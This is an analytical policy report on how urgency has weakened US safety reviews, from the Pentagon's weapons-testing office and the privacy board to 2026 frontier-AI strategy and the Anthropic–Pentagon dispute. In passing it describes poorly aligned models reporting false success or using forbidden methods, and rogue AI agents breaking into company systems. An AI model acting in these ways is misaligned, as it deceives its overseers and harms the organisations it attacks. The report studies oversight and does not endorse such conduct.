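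At the time of the cut, the U.S. Code already required DOT&E to have "sufficient professional staff" for its duties. In December 2025, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money and to make sure the office could pay for help from research centres, according to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk. Congress set no minimum number of staff and did not define "sufficient".

The Pentagon's next budget request for the office was a third of what Congress had just provided. Congress had not reduced the office's duties, although the Pentagon could argue that a smaller office needs less money. Congress had also asked for a report on how the reorganization affected those duties, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, and was still waiting for it in May 2026.

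Congress has not been consistent either. In June 2026 a draft spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $127.4 million for the office in 2027, $15 million more than the Pentagon wanted but 62% less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its version in mid-November.

Some legislators have tried to rebuild DOT&E's staff. The House's defence policy bill for 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. Moore, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed permanent authority to hire directly for the office and for test ranges. Congress had not passed the bill by early September (Congressional Research Service, 2026). GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked legislators to consider whether the office had enough authority over its own staffing.

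On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although all the reports were unclassified. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the site for anyone who knew the address, and it published copies. It argued that the removal appeared to break a law requiring the Pentagon to make its reports to Congress public.

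Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports and reverse the cuts. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they also asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure and whether defence companies had helped decide which programmes to remove from the list. Terrill (2026) reported their demands at the end of August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

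The Stimson Center describes repeated earlier efforts to weaken or abolish the office, including the appointment of directors who approved compromised tests.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether the government's counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks had recommended such a body. Congress created it in 2004 inside the president's office and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party.

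The board can see classified material but can only advise. Its advice has sometimes mattered. In January 2014 it found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of members also concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis. Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015. The board deserves only part of the credit, since Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in 2013 and a federal appeals court had ruled against it a month before Congress acted.

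The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained. Two of the removed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board does not appear to have regained a quorum.

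The 2007 law does not specify when a president may remove a member, so the two sides had to argue about what Congress had implied. Leaving seats empty can disable the board as effectively as removing members. After the 2007 law, the board had no members until 2012, under presidents of both parties, and it lacked a quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018.

### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Legal basis | Independence from the official claiming urgency | Control of money | Timing | Access to secret evidence | Result |
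|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of the cargo scanner | Annual spending laws | Mixed: the Secretary certified, but GAO and the National Academies examined the tests | Blocked full-scale purchases | Before fielding | Yes | DHS cancelled the scanner |
| Conditions on Secure Flight | Annual spending laws | High: GAO works for Congress | Blocked deployment | Before fielding | Yes | TSA redesigned the system, which started years late |
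| *EPIC v. DHS* | Administrative Procedure Act | High: federal judges | None | After fielding | Hardly needed, as the case turned on procedure | Public comment; the scanners stayed |
| DOT&E | Permanent statute | Partial: independent of the buyers, but under the Secretary | None; the Secretary proposes its budget | Before full-rate production, sometimes after first use | Yes, to all Pentagon records it needs | Kept its powers, lost most of its staff |
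| Privacy board | Permanent statute | Partial: a separate agency, but the president can leave it without members | None | Mostly after fielding | Yes | Lost its quorum |

The two checks that changed a system most held back money before the system was in use. Officials needed something from outside their own programme to field the scanner or Secure Flight, and if they did nothing, the money stayed blocked. DOT&E and the privacy board, by contrast, depend on the executive branch to hire staff, request money or nominate members, so officials can weaken them by doing nothing.

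Control of money is not enough to make a review effective. Congress made US-VISIT's funding conditional on a GAO review, as it had for Secure Flight, but DHS opened US-VISIT on time despite GAO's warnings. The outcomes probably differed because Congress required different things of GAO. For US-VISIT, GAO had to review the spending plan, so even a very critical report satisfied the condition. For Secure Flight, GAO had to find that TSA had met the programme's conditions. DOT&E's power over production resembles the US-VISIT condition, because the law requires a completed test and a report but not a good result.

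DOT&E and the board both had access to secrets, so access does not distinguish the review mechanisms that succeeded from those that failed. Some of the work still required it, since GAO could not have detected the practice runs with the cargo scanner from public documents.

The harm done by waiting may matter as much as any of this. Congress could wait because the old monitors kept scanning cargo and the airlines kept checking names. Holding back the armoured trucks for Iraq would have been much harder, because nothing else protected soldiers as well from a large bomb.

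### Does a statute protect a review?

Lawyers and legislators who want to protect a safety review often try to write it into law. DOT&E is a good test of whether this works, because few reviews have such detailed legal protection.

The statute protected part of the office's work. Hegseth kept the office to carry out what he called its "core statutory function" and told it to drop the rest. The required review before full-rate production remains, and a secretary cannot remove it by memorandum. The office also still published a critical annual report for 2025. A body without a statute can fare worse. For example, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

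But the statute protected the office's existence and powers much better than its capacity. A duty to oversee tests does not determine how many people attend the trials or whether they understand radar. The Secretary makes the first judgement about whether staffing is "sufficient". It is unclear who could enforce the requirement in court, since a soldier or taxpayer would struggle to show that a staffing decision injured them. That leaves enforcement to Congress, which has so far responded with letters, hearings, another provision using the word "sufficient", and a House committee's proposal for a budget far below the office's previous one.

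A review mechanism does not always need a statute to survive. NIST's face-recognition tests have no power to stop a purchase, and they have probably lasted because they obstruct nobody. DOT&E, the office that oversees operational weapons testing, is meant to obstruct weapons that do not work, so it will always have opponents inside the Pentagon and depends more on legal protection.

The spending conditions were also statutory, but unlike DOT&E's permanent statute, they expired with each year's law. Because Congress had to renew them, legislators looked at the scanner and Secure Flight every year, with new GAO findings in front of them.

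### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five cases are too few to separate the possible causes. The two most effective checks date from 2003 to 2011, and both losses date from 2025, so a change in Congress's willingness to confront a president could explain much of the difference. Both successes also involved DHS, then a new department with less influence in Congress than the Pentagon.

These cases are well known because they produced audits, lawsuits and hearings. There is little trace when an engineer fixes a fault after a review, or when officials waive a review in a classified programme. Nobody has a full list of the reviews that American officials tried to waive or weaken on grounds of urgency, so the share that survived is unknown.

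A review can also withstand pressure and still be a mistake. The cargo scanner's critics had strong test evidence, and Secure Flight became simpler and less intrusive. But no public study appears to have measured the harm done by the years of delay in either case, such as the hours officers spent on false alarms and travellers spent proving they were not the person on a watch list.

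## How has urgency changed the review of frontier AI in US defence?

Most of the Pentagon's rules on AI come from its own leaders rather than Congress, so a new secretary can rewrite them by memorandum. Pete Hegseth did so in January 2026. President Donald Trump followed in June with a memorandum that also covers the intelligence agencies. Both men cited adversaries to justify moving faster, but Hegseth listed testing among the possible obstacles, while Trump ordered more testing.

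### The rules before 2026

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memorandum turned the principles into an approach called Responsible AI, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, explains that one aim of the plan was to speed up adoption, on the expectation that people would use AI sooner if they trusted it.

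President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, directing agencies to use more AI. An accompanying framework banned a few uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, it required agencies to test the system and assess its risks, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps in writing. Under Biden, companies could also volunteer their frontier models for testing by NIST, the federal laboratory that tests face recognition, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

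### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he describes military AI as a race, tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and states that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. A poorly aligned model might complete a task by a method its user would have forbidden, or report success when it had failed. This technical meaning seems the more natural reading of Hegseth's sentence, which comes just before a passage on AI models. But he did not define the word, and managers also use it for agreement among offices, so he may partly have meant that officials should stop waiting for consensus.

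Hegseth ranked two risks without estimating either, and he applied the same ranking to office work and combat. For some uses the ranking is probably right. If a model fills in a travel form badly, somebody loses ten minutes, and thousands of people could be saving time with it. But the strategy also covers Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for managing battles, up to and including "kill chain execution". A mistake there could kill people. A month's delay might do little harm if the existing method works, or a great deal if it does not.

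### Thirty days from public release

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for future model purchases, which disadvantages companies that are slow to update their military versions.

The order requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a model within 30 days, though it does not oblige anyone to deploy one that has failed a test. But officials responsible for the strategy's main projects must report their deployment speed every month, so they have a reason to avoid tests that might use up the 30 days.

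The 30 days begin at public release, when military testers may be seeing the model for the first time. In a month, they could look for security flaws, run automated question sets and let some staff try the model on real work. They would learn much less about errors that appear only in a long exercise or after users have stopped checking the answers.

Hegseth defends the target by arguing that the Pentagon cannot rely on models that are "months or years old". This is a fair point, because a new model often makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and troops bear the old model's risks until it is replaced. The most useful quick test would therefore give both models the same military tasks and check whether the new one does worse on any of them, but the strategy does not require this.

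### What can the Barrier Removal Board waive?

The strategy orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for "immediate resolution". Hegseth's list of likely obstacles includes authorizations to operate, testing and certification, as well as contracting, hiring and data sharing.

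| Requirement | Who set it | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full-rate production of a major weapon | Congress | No |
| Protection of government computer systems | Congress | No |
| The Pentagon's own steps for granting an authorization to operate | Pentagon leaders | Yes |
| Test policy for software bought on the faster routes | Mostly Pentagon leaders | Yes, except for any part set by statute |
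| The 64 efforts in the 2022 responsible-AI plan | Pentagon leaders | Yes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon leaders | Unclear, because the directive gives its own waiver power to the Deputy Secretary |
| Conditions on spending | Congress | No |

Most checks on a frontier model come from policies the board can waive. The strongest statutory test does not apply to models used for planning or analysis, because they are not major weapons.

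The strategy puts few conditions on a waiver. The board does not have to consult a tester, explain in writing why a check was unnecessary, set an end date or tell Congress. The statutory route for urgent purchases has more safeguards, including notice to Congress and a short operational assessment. The board may well take some of these steps by choice, but it does not appear to have published a list of its waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived duplicate forms or tests that would have found faults.

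Even a statute cannot ensure that officials act on time. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a testing sandbox (a protected place to try out AI), a team to evaluate AI across the department, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing it. The board has no power to waive these duties. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although every deadline had passed. Jordan Kane is a former government adviser, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

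### How the strategy measures success

The CDAO must measure how quickly the strategy's seven main projects deploy AI and move from one version to the next. It also tracks how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Officials will base future funding decisions mainly on usage and mission impact, and the CDAO ranks a longer list of AI projects by "speed and impact".

Neither speed nor usage shows whether a model's answers are correct. Staff may use a tool heavily because its summaries are fluent, even if some leave out an important line. "Mission impact" could capture errors if the CDAO defines it that way. The strategy does not require error rates, incident counts or the number of models that testers rejected. It does require one kind of test, a benchmark for "model objectivity", meant to keep out models whose ideological tuning makes their answers less truthful.

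Other parts of the strategy make refusal harder. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office will re-examine the budget of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. Hegseth later used the same method for counter-drone weapons by requiring officials to record a delay or refusal as a risk.

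The seven projects had six months, until about 9 July, to give their first demonstrations to users. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. Some demonstrations may have taken place in secret. But if the projects were late even after the Pentagon had removed so many rules, review was probably not the main obstacle. Kane and Chaudhry point to shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data. A new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and the Pentagon takes between six and 18 months to accredit its own computing facilities.

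### Trump's June memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and make the most advanced frontier models available "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to government work and buying from several suppliers. The accountability pillar leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbids unlawful surveillance.

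Assurance is the pillar that matters most for safety review. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. The White House text defines robustness as performing well in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a general-purpose model. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Trump therefore ordered agencies to assure something close to what researchers call alignment, which Hegseth had told officials not to wait for.

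The memorandum also orders a series of documents and changes. The main ones that affect review are:

| What agencies must produce | Deadline in 2026 | How it could affect review |
|---|---|---|
| A policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Could restore detailed duties to test and report |
| A classified annex | 3 September | Secret |
| A revised directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Could change which weapons need senior approval |
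| A plan for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | Would give testers somewhere to work, if Congress pays for it |
| Faster procurement | 3 October | Could shorten the time available for tests |
| A joint strategy on AI risk and assurance | 3 October | Would set minimum security practices |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Would let agencies compare and reuse results |

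Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met these deadlines. The annex is secret. The test methods go first to two White House officials, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate". The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revised weapons directive. Some preparation has been visible. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump issued a separate order that month re-establishing the committee that must help write the AI governance policy.

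The governance policy may be the most important item. Trump wants it to match the civilian rules on AI as far as is "appropriate". Those rules require an agency to complete an impact assessment before it uses a high-impact system. ICE had not finished its assessment when it deployed its face-recognition app. Keeping this requirement in the new policy would place a clear check on military and intelligence agencies, while omitting it as not "appropriate" would give them a large exemption.

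The standard test methods were due almost nine months after Hegseth told the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days.

### What did the repeal of Memorandum 25 change?

Trump's memorandum rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework that required tests and risk assessments. Observers disagree about how much this matters. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, because Biden also wanted human commanders to remain responsible for AI. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses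 the memorandum's promises about rights as "lip service".

Horowitz is right that the principles have changed little, but the details have changed more. Biden's framework listed specific steps for high-impact uses and named the officials who could waive them. Trump's memorandum names the qualities a system should have and leaves most of the steps to documents that agencies had yet to write. Horowitz doubts that people will trust Trump's White House to carry out the parts about accountability. People also can't sue to enforce those parts, because the memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights.

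Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump did not say which office is responsible for assurance or provide money for it. This is mostly fair. Trump's memorandum names officials to write the standard test methods, including the Secretary and the NSA director, but it names nobody to test a particular model and report the result before soldiers use it. They also attribute the one-month deployment deadline to the memorandum, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy.

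Trump's memorandum tells agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a clause widely seen as aimed at the AI company Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use. An agency may keep such a company for up to a year at a time, but its head must report the exception in writing to the White House within 30 days. Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's strategy puts similar limits on waiving a test.

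### Who is left to do the reviewing?

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memorandum authorized 10 positions for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

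The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the Pentagon share problems and methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During the gap, four organizations had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, so GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

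Urgency explains only part of this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, apparently while Biden was still president. CDAO officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk, according to Oliverio. Both projects were about using AI responsibly, so the staff were still working on the subject, but there were too few of them to do everything. Hegseth's strategy then increased the amount of AI that needed review but included no request for more reviewers.

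In August 2025 the CDAO stopped reporting to the Deputy Secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. This change may matter as much as the vacancies, because the people who promote responsible AI now work for the official in charge of removing obstacles to AI. That official could insist on good tests, but the Responsible AI staff would find it harder to appeal to anyone more senior.

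GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, in a survey that ran from June to August 2025. Nine had set up or begun to set up a body to oversee AI. Practice was weaker on the individual projects, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports:

- Four of the ten had no requirements that matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets.
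- Four had not identified the operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

The Marine Corps added that it could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where mistakes may be most serious. The Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or models. The ten projects surveyed cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey also predates the strategy, so it describes the system before Hegseth ordered it to move faster.

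The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs, but gave no date for either.

Other reviewers have little spare capacity. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, has about half its former staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones.

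### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini came first. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed".

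Adding the second and third suppliers still took almost nine months. This suggests that contracts and security approvals were slower than the strategy assumed, although the delay does not strictly breach Hegseth's 30-day target, which concerns new versions of models.

All three models are cleared for the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Like other security approvals, the clearance does not cover accuracy, so a secure chatbot could still invent a regulation or misread a supply table.

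The risk depends on the task. OpenAI's version is meant for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Most errors in that work do little harm, and the person who asked can usually correct them. Early wide use is easy to defend, especially since staff without an approved tool may paste official documents into a public one. Errors in planning and logistics are riskier because they can pass through several offices before anyone acts on them. Hegseth also wants GenAI.mil to operate at every level of classification.

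The most secret networks have changed faster. On 1 May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorized to supply frontier models to these networks from one to eight. This reduces its dependence on any single company, one of the aims of Trump's memorandum, but it also creates much more to test. For example, if each company released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its staff, test facilities or legal capacity to match.

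### Were the old barriers worth keeping?

Defenders of the changes have a good case against the old security approvals, which can take so long that a company has replaced the model several times before officials finish. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting an authorization in less than six months. Reciprocity, or reusing another office's approval, often still meant repeating the entire review.

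Even critics accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the barriers the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal". They would go further and make provisional security approval, followed by monitoring, the normal route for AI models that change often.

They complain that evaluation has not kept pace. A security review examines whether a model endangers the network, while an evaluation tests whether the model does what its supplier promised, in what conditions, and how it fails. They argue that the Pentagon can safely speed up security reviews only if evaluation remains a separate and independent check. At present, the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks provided by suppliers, who therefore help to assess their own models.

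Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Because of their age, these figures are a poor guide to the models now in use, but the width of the range is more informative. A supplier's average score may hide a task on which its model is unreliable, and an office can discover this only by testing the model on the office's own work.

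The critics also argue that poor evaluation will eventually slow adoption. Officers may stop using a model that fails in ways nobody warned them about, even for jobs it does well. Owen Daniels of the research centre CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be seen as "the same as operationally effective AI". The 2022 plan was based on the same reasoning. The argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether military units adopt tested models faster than untested ones. Some people will use an unreliable tool if it saves them time, and they are a bigger worry than those who stop using it.

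Both sides could be satisfied on security approvals, where the old process was slow and often checked an outdated version of the software. They still disagree about who should decide whether a model is accurate enough for a given job. Hegseth's strategy leaves that largely to operators, who try the model and send feedback "within days not years". Operators are good judges of whether a tool is useful, but they are worse at noticing when a confident answer is wrong, particularly if they have no independent way to check it.

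### When a security threat led to more testing

In June 2026, fear of cyberattacks led the same administration to ask for a new review. A House Republican Policy Committee (2026) briefing described how frontier models had become able to find unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. A hostile government or criminal group with such a model could do serious damage to banks, power companies and military networks.

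Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, three days before his memorandum on national security AI. It set up a voluntary framework for testing how well frontier models can hack. A company that takes part gives the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Those partners also get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

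The administration had been reluctant, and in late May it abruptly postponed a nearly identical order after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The final order still opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government cannot approve or block a launch under the framework (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

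Officials finished the framework by early August, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). That October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for strengthening the order so that the government would rely on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

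Urgency probably worked differently here because a delay helps defenders. If they see a dangerous model a month before attackers do, they can use the time to repair their software. With a new weapon, a month's delay usually looks like lost time for the troops. The order also imposes most of the delay on companies, so it doesn't force any Pentagon programme to miss a deadline.

People still used competition as an argument against restrictions. In mid-June, more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to lift restrictions on one of Anthropic's models. They cited international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). The need to patch networks is a serious reason, because a model that can help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find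 and fix them.

The order does not fill the gap in military evaluation. A model could undergo a month of hacking tests and reach GenAI.mil a month after its public release without anyone checking how well it summarizes an intelligence report. But if the government let military testers use the early access too, they could have up to 30 more days to test a model, and the Pentagon could still meet Hegseth's target.

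## Can a supplier's own limits stand in for government review?

The company that builds a frontier model often knows more about its faults than the government that buys it. Most of these companies have a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over two such limits, which barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

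### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two bans applied throughout, but the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

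That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude to collect Americans' location, browsing and financial data from data brokers.

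In January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In his AI strategy, he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause prevents a supplier from forbidding any use the law allows, though the Pentagon can still forbid such uses through its own directives.

### The talks of February 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

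Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said current AI could not handle some uses safely and reliably. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the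 United States military".

The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

In 2010, Congress wrote the older of the two laws that Hegseth used, out of concern about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that former CIA director Michael Hayden and other former officials called the law's use against Anthropic a "category error". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking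 Defense (2026) that the designation would probably not hold up in court. The two laws led to two cases, and his prediction held in only one of them.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | The 2010 law on its national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: three appeals judges left the designation in force |
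| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March ruling, but both sides agreed to wait for the Washington judges | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In California, the Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The evidence did not support this, because a Claude model does not change once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic can neither reach it nor see what users type. The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly shape a future model to fit its own moral and policy views.

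Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She also ruled that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had shown no urgency that would justify this. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges gave the claim of urgency more weight. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in an April order they balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

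In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

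Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Washington case was still open in mid-November, and the full court does not appear to have ruled since. Neither case depended on whether Claude is accurate enough to choose targets.

### Taking Claude out

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude moved from late August to 29 September. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that in a March memorandum the Pentagon told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. A second version, dated 2 April, was almost identical but omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had suspended that designation a week earlier but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

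On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors about the ban, telling them to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report back by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). This was hard because a company may not know that a program it buys relies on Claude. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that other offices were sending contractors materially different demands.

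Lin ruled against the contractor ban five days before the laboratory's deadline, but the laboratory does not appear to have publicly withdrawn its letter. After a ruling against the Pentagon, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October. The ban put testers under a new deadline because every replacement also needed checking.

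### What Memorandum 11 demands of suppliers

Trump's June 2026 memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule on changes would help safety review because officers would keep using the version that testers examined. Claude seems to have already met that condition on the Pentagon's systems.

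The words "prevent use" are harder to interpret. Anthropic's limits were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It could object, sue or stop supplying new models, and an official might decide that any of these amounted to preventing use.

This matters because the memorandum orders agencies to drop companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" against its policies. Where the law permits, agencies can end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken it, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, interprets the order in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not state that aim directly, and a single refusal might not count as a pattern.

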